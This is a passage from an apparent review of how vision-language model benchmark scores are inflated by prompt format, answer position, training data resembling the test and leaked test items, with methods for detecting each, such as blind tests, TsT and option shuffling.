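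Liu and colleagues suggest two causes for InstructBLIP's tendency to give short answers. Its training data mixed short and long answers, but the prompts often did not indicate which to give. Its developers also trained only the small module between the image encoder and the language model, so that module had to control answer length as well as pass on the image. LLaVA-1.5's developers used explicit format instructions and trained the language model too. LLaVA-1.5 could describe a man ironing clothes on the back of a moving car in one word, one sentence or a paragraph, as requested. This comparison does not show which of the two changes mattered more.

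Visual training can also make a model worse at following a format it used to handle. Shiono and colleagues replaced the language model in LLaVA-1.5 with Llama 2-Chat 7B or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained the resulting models on LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a standard set of visual instructions that does not specify output formats. They then gave the models text-only classification tasks in which the prompt set the exact labels, sometimes arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar". The models had lower F1 than the original language models, but their recall was high relative to F1, meaning that they often included the right label in a longer sentence.

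Adding 5,000 examples with explicit format instructions, about 3% of the training mixture, raised F1 again. With Llama 3.1, recall barely changed (66.9% to 67.4%), so nearly all of the improvement came from dropping unnecessary words. With Llama 2, recall rose from 49.9% to 59.8%, so the model also gave the correct label more often, although recall also counts responses that name both labels. The extra examples fixed the answer format without much harm to visual conversation. Scores on LLaVA-Bench, a small test of that ability, changed by −1.0 point with Llama 2 and +3.6 with Llama 3.1.

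### Letters, brackets and answer positions

Even the punctuation around the answer options can change a model's score. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven open VLMs on five benchmarks with 48 versions of the same prompt, combining four kinds of option label (such as A/B/C/D or 1/2/3/4), four ways of punctuating the label and three ways of separating the options. They also rotated the order of the options (circular evaluation) to keep it from affecting the result.

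On A-OKVQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, LLaVA-OV moved from second-lowest to first when the format changed, a difference of nearly 50 points. Much of the instability came from tokenisation, which divides text into the units a language model processes. A tokeniser may split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the prompt never contains the plain "A" that the model is supposed to produce. In formats where this happened, average accuracy fell by 43.4 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 30.6 for LLaVA-OV. Accuracy did not fall for Phi-4 or Qwen2.5-VL, and Gemma-3's tokeniser always kept the label separate. MMMU and MMMU-Pro both use the "(A)" style.

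Most models' scores varied less than this, and the effect is smaller in newer models. GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% on V\*Bench, a test of fine visual detail. That difference of about four points is still enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

When a model's score varies widely with the prompt format, the low score is usually the misleading one. Rosenthal and colleagues chose the best format for each model on one benchmark and applied it to the others. On A-OKVQA, this raised LLaVA-1.5's score by 65 points and LLaVA-OV's by 48 compared with the benchmark's standard format, while Gemma-3's fell by 0.6. The standard format had hidden most of what the two LLaVA models could do. A new version of LLaVA-1.5 with a better tokeniser could have gained dozens of points on A-OKVQA with no change to its vision.

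The position of the right answer can inflate a score. In a 2026 experiment on 3D reasoning, researchers showed models two views of an object and asked how many blocks it contained. Gemma4-31B answered 35% of the questions correctly without answer options. Its score rose to 78% when the researchers offered five options in numerical order, with the correct count always third. Without the images, it scored 0% when it had no options and 100% when it had them, because it picked the third option every time.

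The result shows that a model can get a perfect score from the format alone. But this layout was designed as a control, so the result is not evidence that ordinary benchmarks contain such an obvious pattern. Across 12 open models with no training on the task, accuracy averaged 39 points higher with the fixed layout than with open answers. If a benchmark's training and test questions shared a similar pattern, instruction tuning could teach it to models directly.

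### Taking the options away

Removing the options altogether is a stronger change. In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) did this for AI2D, the science-diagram benchmark, while building DatBench, a cleaned collection of tests. They gave 27 open models of 1 to 10 billion parameters the same questions without options, and a language model judged whether each free answer meant the same as the correct one. Average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. The model that scored highest with options lost nearly 35 points.

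Lucky guessing explains only a small part of this 37-point drop. If a model can answer a fraction k of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 77.56% corresponds to k = 70%, so guessing contributes about 7 points. The other 30 may arise because models can eliminate implausible options or pick out an answer they could not have produced, because some questions become vague without their options, or because a judge rejects acceptable paraphrases. Joshi and colleagues avoided the most obvious vague cases by keeping the options for questions such as "Which of the following..." and using circular evaluation for them.

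Piercy and colleagues offer a way to separate some of these sources. They tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on six video benchmarks with and without answer options. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, rated each free answer from 0 to 100, and a rating of 80 or more counted as correct. A separate program then matched each free answer to the closest option.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Free answer, Claude judge | Free answer, GPT judge | Free answer matched to an option |
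|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7% | 63.2% | 54.0% | 77.1% |
| EgoSchema | 80.6% | 22.6% | 30.2% | 73.9% |
| LVBench | 84.1% | 63.8% | 56.0% | 67.7% |
| QBench-Video | 74.7% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 66.2% |
| Perception Test | 82.6% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 69.8% |
| Video-MME v2 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 49.3% |

On EgoSchema, most of the model's free answers were close enough to identify the right option, even though its accuracy appears to collapse without options. The judges' average rating was 58 out of 100, so many answers must have been partly right but below the threshold. Matching free answers to the options recovered much less of the loss on Video-MME v2, which suggests that the options provided information the model had not worked out itself. Matching is also lenient, since a vague answer may fit one option better than the others without being correct.

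Piercy and colleagues also tested when the answer options help. Gaia, a proprietary agent that examines a video over several steps, searched without the options and saw them only when giving its final answer. Its accuracy was at most 3.1 points lower than when it had the options from the start. The options therefore did little to guide the search and mattered mainly at the final answer, where they may have helped Gaia express what it had found or rule out alternatives.

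Free answers can also distort test scores, because the result depends on the judge. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) reviews evidence that language-model judges can be biased, inconsistent and open to manipulation. In the table above, the choice of judge alone changes the NExT-QA score by 9 points.

### Rewriting the questions

A model may also learn how a benchmark's questions are usually phrased. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each. Three of the four drew on the original question to varying degrees, and the fourth used only the image. All eleven VLMs they tested scored lower on all four types of new question. Qwen3.5-9B scored 69.3% on the original questions and 42.0% on those written from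 the image alone.

Singla and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models rely on the text of familiar questions, but their own blind test makes this doubtful. Without images, six open models scored only 5% to 9% on the original questions, far too little to account for drops of 25 points or more. The new questions were also harder, even though the images were the same. Claude rated the original questions 2.5 out of 5 for difficulty and the image-only set 4.1. Human reviewers also had to correct 42.8% of the generated answers in that set.

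Comparing models with each other is more informative, because they all faced the same harder questions. Phi-4 Multimodal led Llama-3.2 11B Vision by 10 points on the original questions, 49.8% to 39.8%, but trailed it on all four new sets by 4 to 9 points. This is consistent with Phi-4 being better fitted to the style of public benchmarks. However, this is only one of 55 pairs, and the two models may differ in the skills that the harder questions require. Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, ranked second on the original questions and first on the image-only set.

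### Testing whether a gain survives

These experiments suggest a general test for a claimed improvement: keep the content fixed, change the form, and run both the old and the new model on each version. If G₀ is the new model's lead in the official format and G₁ to Gₙ are its leads in n altered formats, then

surviving share = average of G₁ to Gₙ / G₀

A share near 1 means that the improvement does not depend on the format, and a share near 0 means that it belongs almost entirely to the official one. The calculation uses leads because a change of format often lowers every model's score. It is useful only when G₀ is clearly larger than sampling noise, and chance levels need correction if the number of options changes. Each kind of change also has its own confounder:

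| What to change | What a lost gain suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the question | Familiarity with the benchmark's phrasing | A harder question or a wrong gold answer |
| The order, labels and punctuation of the options | Reliance on a position or label | A tokeniser that merges the label with a bracket |
| The answer type, from options to free text | Elimination or recognition of options | A strict judge, or a question that is unclear without its options |

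Shuffling the options can also help to reveal memorised items, so a gain that disappears under this change needs a separate check for contamination.

Rescoring the old model's saved responses with a more lenient rule is a useful first step before running any new versions. If the old model wrote "the shirt is yellow" where the scorer wanted "yellow", lenient scoring raises its score to match the new model's. In that case the old model's original score was too low, and users who do not need one-word answers will see no difference between the models. If the old model's answers are still wrong under the lenient rule, the gain involves more than format.

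LLaVA's habit of saying "yes" falls between these cases. A wrong "yes" is an error under any reasonable scoring rule, so the low MME score was at least partly deserved, and teaching the model to say "no" made it more useful for yes/no questions. But the model may already have had much of the ability to tell when the answer should be "no", and a rise of several hundred points greatly overstates any change in what it could see.

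In video tests by Piercy and colleagues, Gaia led another agent, Active Video Perception, by 9.2 points on EgoSchema with multiple choice. With free answers, both agents' scores fell by more than 55 points, but Gaia still led by 9.0 points according to the Claude judge and 8.8 according to the GPT judge. Gemini 3.6 Flash on its own led a third agent, Deep Video Discovery, by 6.8 points with multiple choice. With free answers, it led by 4.6 points according to the GPT judge but trailed by 2.8 according to the Claude judge, so one judge would not have been enough to decide whether its lead survived.

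## Training on data made like the test

A model can overfit a benchmark without seeing any of the test questions if it trains on examples from the same source. While developing LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues added the training set of GQA, a benchmark of short-answer questions about photographs, to the model's training data. Its GQA score rose from 51.4 to 62.0, but its score on MM-Vet, which uses GPT-4 to grade conversational answers, rose only from 30.3 to 30.7.

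MM-Vet is small enough that sampling noise can hide a real gain of several points, so MME, the yes/no benchmark, is a useful second check. Adding the GQA data raised the MME score by 19.2 on a scale of 2,000. Adding ShareGPT chatbot conversations next raised it by 41.5 and left the GQA score unchanged. GQA's training set may still have taught the model something about photographs that MM-Vet and MME rarely test, so the 10.6-point gain on GQA is not necessarily all test-specific. But judged by GQA scores alone, adding the GQA data would look like the biggest improvement in the project.

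The same divide appears between models. Liu and colleagues mark a score with an asterisk if the model trained on that dataset's images or annotations. Among the general-purpose models, marked GQA scores range from 57.5 to 64.7 and unmarked ones from 38.4 to 49.5. Qwen-VL, which trained on GQA, beat the much larger IDEFICS-80B by 14.1 points there. On VizWiz, where neither model's score is marked, Qwen-VL trailed by 0.8 points. VizWiz is a rough check because scores depend heavily on whether a model answers "unanswerable" when it should, but if Qwen-VL's lead on GQA came from better general visual ability, it should have had some advantage on VizWiz too.

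### What the shared source gives away

GQA's training set is in-distribution training data for the GQA test because both come from the same source, though the training set does not contain the test items. A model trained on such data can learn how the questions are phrased, what the images look like and which answers are common.

In the chart benchmarks FigureQA and DVQA, plotting software draws the charts in a handful of predefined types, and fixed templates generate the questions. ChartQA uses real charts, but from only four websites, each with a uniform chart style. A model trained on these datasets can learn where the legend usually sits and the few things the questions cover.

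Answer frequencies can be just as regular. VSI-Bench tests spatial understanding with videos of indoor scenes, and Brown and colleagues found that more than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". CV-Bench, a benchmark of basic visual skills, includes questions about which object is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that mention one.

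A simple formula gives the most that a model could gain from such regularities without the image. Let q be the text of a question with its answer options, and let P(a | q) be the probability that answer a is correct for that text. A model that sees only the text can do no better than choose the likeliest answer each time, so

best blind accuracy = average over q of max P(a | q)

where the maximum is over the possible answers. Suppose that for half of a benchmark's four-option questions, the wording points to an answer that is right 90% of the time, and that the other half give nothing away. The best blind accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 57.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

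These probabilities depend on how the makers produced the questions, so a model can learn them from a training set produced the same way. Using a held-out split from the same source does not prevent this, just as VQA's test-reserve did not. The formula also omits any gain from familiar-looking images, which a blind test cannot measure.

### The CharXiv stress test

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) tested how much open VLMs depended on this kind of familiarity. At the time, several open models outscored proprietary ones on public chart questions. Many of their developers had included the chart benchmarks' training sets in the models' instruction data.

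The researchers took 174 questions from DVQA, FigureQA and ChartQA, as they appear in MathVista, a collection of visual mathematics tests. They then made two altered copies by hand:

- In the modified-question set, each chart stayed the same, but the researchers wrote a new question that departed from the templates.
- In the modified-chart set, they replaced each chart with one of similar visual complexity from a scientific paper, chosen so that the same type of question still applied.

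They kept "yes" and "no" equally common among the answers and scored all three sets with MathVista's procedure. All seven open models tested had been trained on DVQA and ChartQA. The comparison group was proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Reka.

Most of the open models did much worse on both altered sets. SPHINX V2 had the largest drop, from 63.2% (110 correct answers) on the original questions to 28.7% (50) on the new ones. The proprietary models scored about the same on all three sets.

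With only 174 questions, each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. SPHINX V2's drop of 34.5 points has a 95% interval of roughly ±10 points, so chance cannot explain it. Nor can a new visual style, because the charts were the same. The new questions may have required finer detail than the old ones, and Wang and colleagues note that low input resolution limited SPHINX V2 on their own, more complex charts.

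### Why the comparison group matters

A model's score may drop on new questions because it overfit the old ones or because the new ones are harder, as were those that Singla and colleagues rewrote. A comparison group helps distinguish between the two explanations.

Each model's drop combines the change in difficulty with the loss of whatever advantage it had on the original test. A model that never adapted to the original test has no such advantage to lose, so its drop estimates the change in difficulty alone. Subtracting it leaves the fitted model's lost advantage:

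excess drop = (S_f − S′_f) − (S_c − S′_c)

S_f and S_c are the scores of the fitted model and the comparison model on the original test, and S′_f and S′_c are their scores on the altered one. SPHINX V2 fell by 34.5 points on the new chart questions, and almost all of that drop counts as excess because the proprietary models' scores barely changed. If a proprietary model had fallen by 30 points, SPHINX V2's excess drop would have been only 4.5 points, and harder questions would have explained nearly all of its decline.

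The subtraction works only if the extra difficulty would have lowered both models' scores by about the same amount. That is doubtful when one model is much weaker, since slightly harder questions may lower a weak model's score and leave a strong one's unchanged. The original scores make this less of a concern here, because many of the open models had matched or beaten the proprietary models on the 174 original questions. If those scores reflected equally good chart reading, slightly different questions should not have produced such a large gap between them.

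The comparison models must also not have been trained on data like the test. Companies seldom disclose their training data, and a proprietary model may well have trained on ChartQA. If so, part of its drop would come from losing the benefit of that training, and subtracting its drop from the open model's would understate how much of the open model's drop comes from overfitting.

Sampling noise also grows, because the excess drop is calculated from four scores. With 174 questions and scores near those of SPHINX V2, an excess below about 14 points could be due to chance if the four scores vary independently. The method therefore needs either a large effect, as here, or many more questions.

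These results do not prove that chart training data caused the excess, because the open and proprietary models also differed in size, architecture and other ways, and the experiment did not include a version of SPHINX V2 trained without the chart data. Wang and colleagues therefore present the similarity between training and test data only as a possible explanation. They found a further hint in CharXiv, a benchmark they later built from 2,323 charts in scientific papers. On charts with six or more subplots, performance on basic descriptive questions fell by 30% to 50% for open models and by 10% to 30% for proprietary models. DVQA and ChartQA, which many open models had trained on, contain no charts with subplots.

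CharXiv also has harder questions that require reasoning about the chart. In 2024, SPHINX V2 answered 16.1% of these correctly. The best open model, InternVL Chat V1.5, answered 29.2% correctly, and the best proprietary model, GPT-4o, answered 47.1%. People scored 80.5%. GPT-4o scored only 10.8% when it had to guess without the chart, so the question text alone was little help.

Models have since overtaken the human score. Claude Opus 4.8 equalled it at 80.5% without tools, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88.9%, or 93.5% with tools. The open models' failures in 2024 therefore don't indicate how well current models read charts. It is unclear how much of the rise would carry over to charts from other sources. CharXiv's validation answers are public, and developers can easily make training questions from other scientific papers. Repeating the stress test on CharXiv, with a suitable comparison group,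 would show whether its scores have begun to depend on familiarity too.

### Measuring what a test set gives away

The chart experiment required hand-written questions and a group of models to compare. Brown and colleagues developed a cheaper check that examines the benchmark directly. An ordinary blind test reveals what a model can already answer without the image, but not what it could learn to answer after studying similar questions. Their Test-set Stress-Test (TsT) measures the second quantity by training a text-only model on the test set itself:

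1. Divide the test questions at random into five equal parts, or folds.
2. Train a language model on the questions, answer options and gold answers of four folds, without any images.
3. Score it on the fifth fold, which it has not seen.
4. Repeat until each fold has served once as the unseen one, and average the scores over all questions.
5. Subtract the score of the same language model before any of this training (its zero-shot score).

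The subtraction removes what the model knew from pretraining and leaves what it learned from the other test questions. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. For a numerical question, the score is higher the closer the model's answer is to the correct number. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a text-only model with 7 billion parameters. The whole procedure took about 36 minutes on one processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions.

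| Benchmark | Zero-shot score | Score after training on the other folds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the differences before rounding the scores.)

The two benchmarks with the largest gains, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, generate their questions from templates. MMMU does not use such templates, and training on four fifths of its questions did not improve accuracy on the rest. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, apparently by relying mostly on general knowledge.

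Brown and colleagues therefore distinguish knowledge-based shortcuts from statistical ones. A model can estimate a refrigerator's height because it learned the usual dimensions in pretraining, but it could learn that "2" is the most common answer to counting questions only from VSI-Bench or similar data. Results for LLaVA-OneVision, an open VLM available in three sizes, fit this distinction. With larger language models, its blind score rose on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench.

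An ordinary blind test can miss statistical shortcuts. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, both close to chance. A designer relying on these scores would have judged the two benchmarks equally safe. After training on the other folds of each benchmark, the model gained 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

To find out which patterns matter, Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, a simple model that combines many decision trees, on hand-picked features. When it estimated the size of an object in VSI-Bench, the average size for that type of object accounted for about 97% of the forest's total feature importance. Dishwashers, for instance, hardly vary in size, so a model barely needs the video to estimate the size of a particular one.

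The exact gains depend on the details of the test. Before training, Qwen2-7B often began its answers to CV-Bench questions with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave those answers the credit expected from chance. Counting them as wrong would raise the CV-Bench gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points, but the increase would come from learning the answer format. Repeated runs on CV-Bench also gave gains from about 13 to 18 points. For MMMU, counting how often the model's top choice was correct, instead of averaging probabilities, changes the result from −0.7 to a gain of 5.4 points. That is still far below the gain on VSI-Bench, but we can't conclude that MMMU has no learnable patterns.

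Random folds can also put questions about the same room in both the training and test data, so that the model learns about the room itself. Keeping each scene within a single fold reduced the VSI-Bench gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of the gain came from patterns that hold across scenes.

TsT gives a lower bound on the patterns a model could exploit, because a stronger language model might find more and TsT misses any that involve the image, such as a familiar chart style. Its language model is also trained on the gold answers to four fifths of the test, which a VLM under evaluation does not normally see. Testing whether a VLM could learn the same patterns from ordinary training data would take a different experiment.

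### Ten thousand questions from the same templates

Brown and colleagues ran that experiment with LLaVA-Video-7B, an open VLM that accepts video. They generated 10,000 new questions with VSI-Bench's templates, using indoor scenes from the training splits of ScanNet, ScanNet++ and ARKitScenes. The questions covered every question type in the benchmark except route planning, with at most 20 of each type per scene. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these questions, then scored it on VSI-Bench with and without the videos.

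| LLaVA-Video-7B | With video | Blind | Vision-blind gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Gain | +20.4 | +18.8 | +1.6 |

The fine-tuned model scored higher without the videos (44.7) than the original model did with them (36.7). Fine-tuning raised the score by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so the 20.4-point rise could be mistaken on a leaderboard for a large advance in spatial understanding. The fine-tuned model's score without the videos was also close to the 42.7 that Qwen2-7B reached after training on the test set itself. The two models and their scoring rules differ, so the match may be partly accidental, but it suggests that a developer with the templates has little need for the test answers.

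The model's vision may have improved even though the gap changed little. For example, fine-tuning might have taught the model both to count chairs in a video and to answer "2" without one. If a scene has two chairs, the model is right either way, so its better counting does not widen the gap. There is some evidence of a real visual gain, because more of the improvement depended on the video after Brown and colleagues removed the most predictable questions, but the 20.4 points alone are not enough to determine how large that gain was.

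Fine-tuning also taught the model what kind of answer each template expects, which may explain some of the blind gain. A model that learned either better answer style or common room sizes would score higher on the benchmark without understanding space any better.

### Answering X-ray questions without the X-rays

Rigid templates and simple answers could explain why VSI-Bench can be gamed. Chest radiology should be harder to game, because the diagnosis depends on the patient's X-ray. Asadi and colleagues tested this with ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. The questions ask, for example, whether a finding is present, where it is, or which diagnosis fits best.

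The researchers started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images. It came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its pretraining data is unlikely to have included the benchmark. The researchers trained the model on 100,000 questions and answers from the public training set, with every image removed, then tested it on the benchmark's private held-out questions. It scored higher than all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

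We can learn very little about the radiologists from this kind of comparison. They had the X-rays but had not studied 100,000 ReXVQA questions, and neither, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, had the leading models. The text-only model had learned which answers tend to go with which wordings and sets of options, but the experiment does not identify the patterns the model used. Some may be real medical regularities, such as how common a condition is, while others may come from the way the makers generated the questions. Asadi and colleagues suspect that language models leave patterns of this second kind when they help to write benchmark questions.

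Whatever patterns the model used, the result is strong evidence that a high ReXVQA score does not require reading an X-ray. The private test set kept the answers secret, but its questions were similar enough to the public training questions for the patterns to carry over. The model also learned to write explanations that described findings in the missing images. Some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own, so a reader who checked them as well as the score might not have noticed the problem.

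The model would be useless in a clinic because it would give the same answer for two patients whenever their doctors asked the same question with the same options, even if only one patient had a collapsed lung.

### Medical models on unfamiliar data

The ReXVQA model was a deliberate demonstration. Developers of medical VLMs want their models to read images, but the training sets of widely used benchmarks often end up in their training data too. *MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the resulting gains carry over. It draws on 410 biomedical image datasets and excludes those that medical VLMs often train on.

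They compared each medical model with the general-purpose model it was built from. This is a better comparison group than the one in the chart study because the two models in each pair share an architecture and a starting point. Both models also answer the same new questions, so a change in difficulty affects both.

Every medical model beat its general-purpose counterpart on the older pathology benchmark, PathVQA, and the older radiology benchmarks, VQA-RAD and SLAKE. On the matching parts of MMBU, OctoMed still beat its starting model, MedGemma stayed about level with its own, and the two Lingshu models did worse than theirs. OctoMed and the smaller Lingshu model both started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the starting model does not explain why OctoMed's gain carried over and the Lingshu model's did not.

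Across all of MMBU's multiple-choice classification questions, Lingshu-32B beat its starting model on 13.8% of questions and lost on 12.4%, with ties on the rest. So medical training did not harm the model everywhere, but this is a tiny advantage for a model trained on more than 7 million multimodal examples.

D'Cunha and colleagues mention exposure to related training data as one possible explanation and say that their comparison does not isolate it. The older benchmarks also cover fewer types of images and ask different kinds of questions, so a model could have learned real radiology from its training data and still struggle with the kinds of scans that MMBU adds. To isolate the effect of related training data, developers would have to train two copies of a model, one with the older benchmarks' training sets and one with the same amount of medical data from elsewhere, and compare both on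 MMBU.

### Is it legitimate to train on the task?

Many developers would see nothing wrong with training on data made like the test. GQA and VQA v2 have training splits so that people can train on them, and machine learning normally involves learning a task from examples. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues take the same view of such training for language models.

Training on data made like the test is reasonable when the model will be used on the same kind of data. A company that needs to read charts from one accounting program should train its model on charts from that program. Held-out charts from that program are then the best test, because familiar layouts will help the model just as much in daily use. Poor performance on charts from scientific papers would hardly matter to this company.

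Even a user with a narrow task needs the blind score, which is the model's score without the images, to check that the model is using the images and not only the questions. Someone who asks how many chairs are in a room wants to know about that particular room. A model that relies on answer frequencies might always say "2" and be right half the time, but its answer would be the same for every room.

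The objection fails when a developer presents the score as evidence of general ability. LLaVA-1.5 scored 62.0 on GQA after training on GQA questions, while InstructBLIP scored 49.5 without such training, so the 12.5-point difference reflects both better vision and better preparation for the test. A fairer comparison would give both models the same task training first, or test both on data from a different source. OctoMed kept its advantage on data from a different source, but the Lingshu models did not.

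Readers can allow for the difference only if they know what each model trained on. The asterisks that Liu and colleagues added make this easy, but outsiders cannot add them for most proprietary models because the training data is unpublished. Even an open model's developers may not know which datasets supplied the text and images they collected from the web. For those models, a gain on a benchmark with a public training set, or with templates that anyone can copy, is weak evidence of general ability unless the model also improves on questions and images from other sources.

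## Leaked test items and how to detect them

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes some of the actual test items, not just data made to resemble them. It often happens without the developers' knowledge. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two forms in vision-language models. In text-only contamination, the underlying language model's pretraining text includes a test question, with or without its answer. In cross-modal contamination, the multimodal training data includes a test question together with its image.

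A text-only leak should raise the blind score (the score without images), since the model can recall the answer from the question. A cross-modal leak may help only when the model also has the image to prompt its recall. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) produced such a case in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* by training LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMStar for three epochs (full passes through the data). Its score with images rose from 37.8% to 50.7%, but its blind score fell from 19.4% to 8.7%. MMStar's leakage metric, which is based on a rise in the blind score, would have missed this leak even though it covered the whole benchmark.

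### How test items get into training data

Each training stage has its own routes:

| Training stage | What can leak | Typical route |
|---|---|---|
| Text pretraining | The question, perhaps with its answer | Web pages that reproduce or discuss the benchmark |
| Image-text alignment | The image, with a caption or the question | Web collections that share a photo source with the benchmark |
| Instruction tuning | The image, question and answer | Benchmark datasets that developers mix into the instruction data |

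Some newer models learn from text and images together from the start, so a complete test item can leak in pretraining.

A leaked test question may not match the original word for word. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026), a paper on text models, describes two ways reworded questions can enter training data by accident. Developers may train on examples from another model that closely mirror the test, or on web data that includes discussions rephrasing it.

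Outsiders usually cannot count the leaked items. Song and colleagues read the published descriptions of eight open models' training data and could mostly establish only that an overlap was possible. For instance, VQA v2 and the COCO Caption benchmark both take their photographs from MS COCO, so a model trained on VQA v2 may have seen COCO Caption's test photographs with different text. InternVL2's instruction data included ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, but it may have included only the training split and not the test questions.

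Song and colleagues also looked for text-only leaks by giving six language models the MMStar questions without the images and telling them to say "I don't know" when unsure. LLaMA2-7B scored highest, at 25.6%. It left 238 of the 1,000 questions unanswered and got about 34% of the rest right, somewhat better than guessing. Song and colleagues attribute such results to leaked text, but general knowledge and shortcuts could also explain them.

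### Measuring overlap with public training sets

When the training data is public, researchers can search it for test items. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*, compared three benchmarks (SEED-Bench, MMBench and MME) with three training sets (100 million image-text pairs from the web collection LAION, the smaller web collection CC3M, and COCO Caption). They used a two-step matching rule:

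1. Compare each test image with the training images using CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors. If the similarity score exceeds 0.9, count the test image as contaminated.
2. For each matched pair, ask GPT-4 whether the caption of the training image gives the answer to the test question. If it does, count the question as contaminated too.

The rate reached 84.46% for images alone and 33.13% for images with questions. These are the highest values among nine pairs of benchmark and training set, so they are not typical.

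A match under this rule is weak evidence of an inflated score. CLIP compares what pictures show, so two different photographs of a red bus may pass the threshold. The caption "a red bus on a city street" would then contain the answer to "What colour is the bus?" even if the test photograph was never in the training set. A model that did train on the same photograph may not have memorised it, and may get the answer from the image instead. The rates also provide no evidence about a model that never used these training sets.

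Similarity searches can flag benchmark images that are not duplicates. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, searched 1.85 million figures from medical papers for images in three medical benchmarks. They set the similarity threshold so that only 1% of the figures would match another figure in the collection. One image encoder flagged 19.8% of the images in the English version of SLAKE, and a stricter one flagged 4.2%. The researchers then inspected all 20 images that either encoder had flagged. At most one was a true duplicate, and the other 19 matched scans of different patients that showed the same body part from the same angle.

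Xu and colleagues also checked whether the overlap helped models answer correctly. They compared the probability that four open VLMs assigned to the correct answers on 247 questions about flagged images and 814 questions about other images. Two models assigned slightly higher probabilities on the flagged questions and two assigned slightly lower ones, so there was no consistent advantage.

Real duplication can be extensive when two datasets share a source. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) reports that 401 of the 558 test images (71.9%) in KTVIC, a Vietnamese captioning dataset, were near-duplicates of training images in another Vietnamese dataset. The search used a network designed to recognise copies of an image, which suits this task better than CLIP.

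Much lower percentages in other studies are often shares of the training data, whereas Yang and colleagues report shares of the test. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) used copy detection with a stricter threshold to compare four open training collections with 66 benchmarks. They flagged 1.02% of the images in their own collection and 2.15% to 3.05% in the other three. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that 0.19% of a training corpus overlapped with 62 evaluations. If a training set of one million images contains one copy of every image in a 1,000-image test, the overlap is 0.1% of the training set but 100% of the test.

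Even a small share of the training data can affect test scores. When Wiedmann and colleagues retrained small models without the flagged images, average scores fell by 1.6 to 3.7 points. Some of this drop may come from removing images the original models had memorised, and some from removing useful training examples that resembled the test.

### Shuffling the options and retranslating the captions

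Without access to the training data, researchers can only look for signs of memorisation in a model's answers. One way to do this is with a perturbed test, a copy of the test with the images, wording or options altered so that memorised answers no longer help. If the altered items are no harder, a lower score on them than on the originals suggests the model had memorised the originals.

MM-Detect, the method developed by Song and colleagues, makes two kinds of change. For multiple-choice questions, it shuffles the options so that the right answer moves to a new position. For captions, it hides one word and asks the model to fill the gap. It then repeats the task with a version of the caption that Google Translate has turned into Chinese and back into English, which keeps most of the meaning but changes much of the wording. The main measure is the change in accuracy:

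Δ = accuracy after the change − accuracy before it

To test the method on known leaks, Song and colleagues trained copies of LLaVA-1.5-7B with 1,340 ScienceQA test questions inserted near the beginning, middle or end of the instruction data. They trained another copy with 2,000 questions from ScienceQA's training split instead, as a case of in-distribution training data.

| Training data | Original order | Shuffled order | Δ |
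|---|---|---|---|
| No ScienceQA questions added | 61.4% | 61.5% | +0.1 |
| Test questions, early | 71.5% | 68.1% | −3.4 |
| Test questions, middle | 69.4% | 67.3% | −2.1 |
| Test questions, late | 70.2% | 66.9% | −3.3 |
| Training-split questions | 64.3% | 63.8% | −0.5 |

The early leak raised the score by 10.1 points in the original order and by 6.6 points after shuffling. Shuffling removed only about a third of the advantage, so the 3.4-point drop greatly understates how much the leak inflated the score. The model had probably learned the right answers as well as their positions. Part of the remaining 6.6 points may be ordinary learning, since the training-split questions raised the shuffled score by 2.3 points.

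On NoCaps, a captioning benchmark, retranslating the captions removed most of the gain from a late leak. The leak raised the score from 33.0% to 38.7% with the original captions but only from 32.1% to 32.6% with the retranslated ones.

### Is a three-point drop severe?

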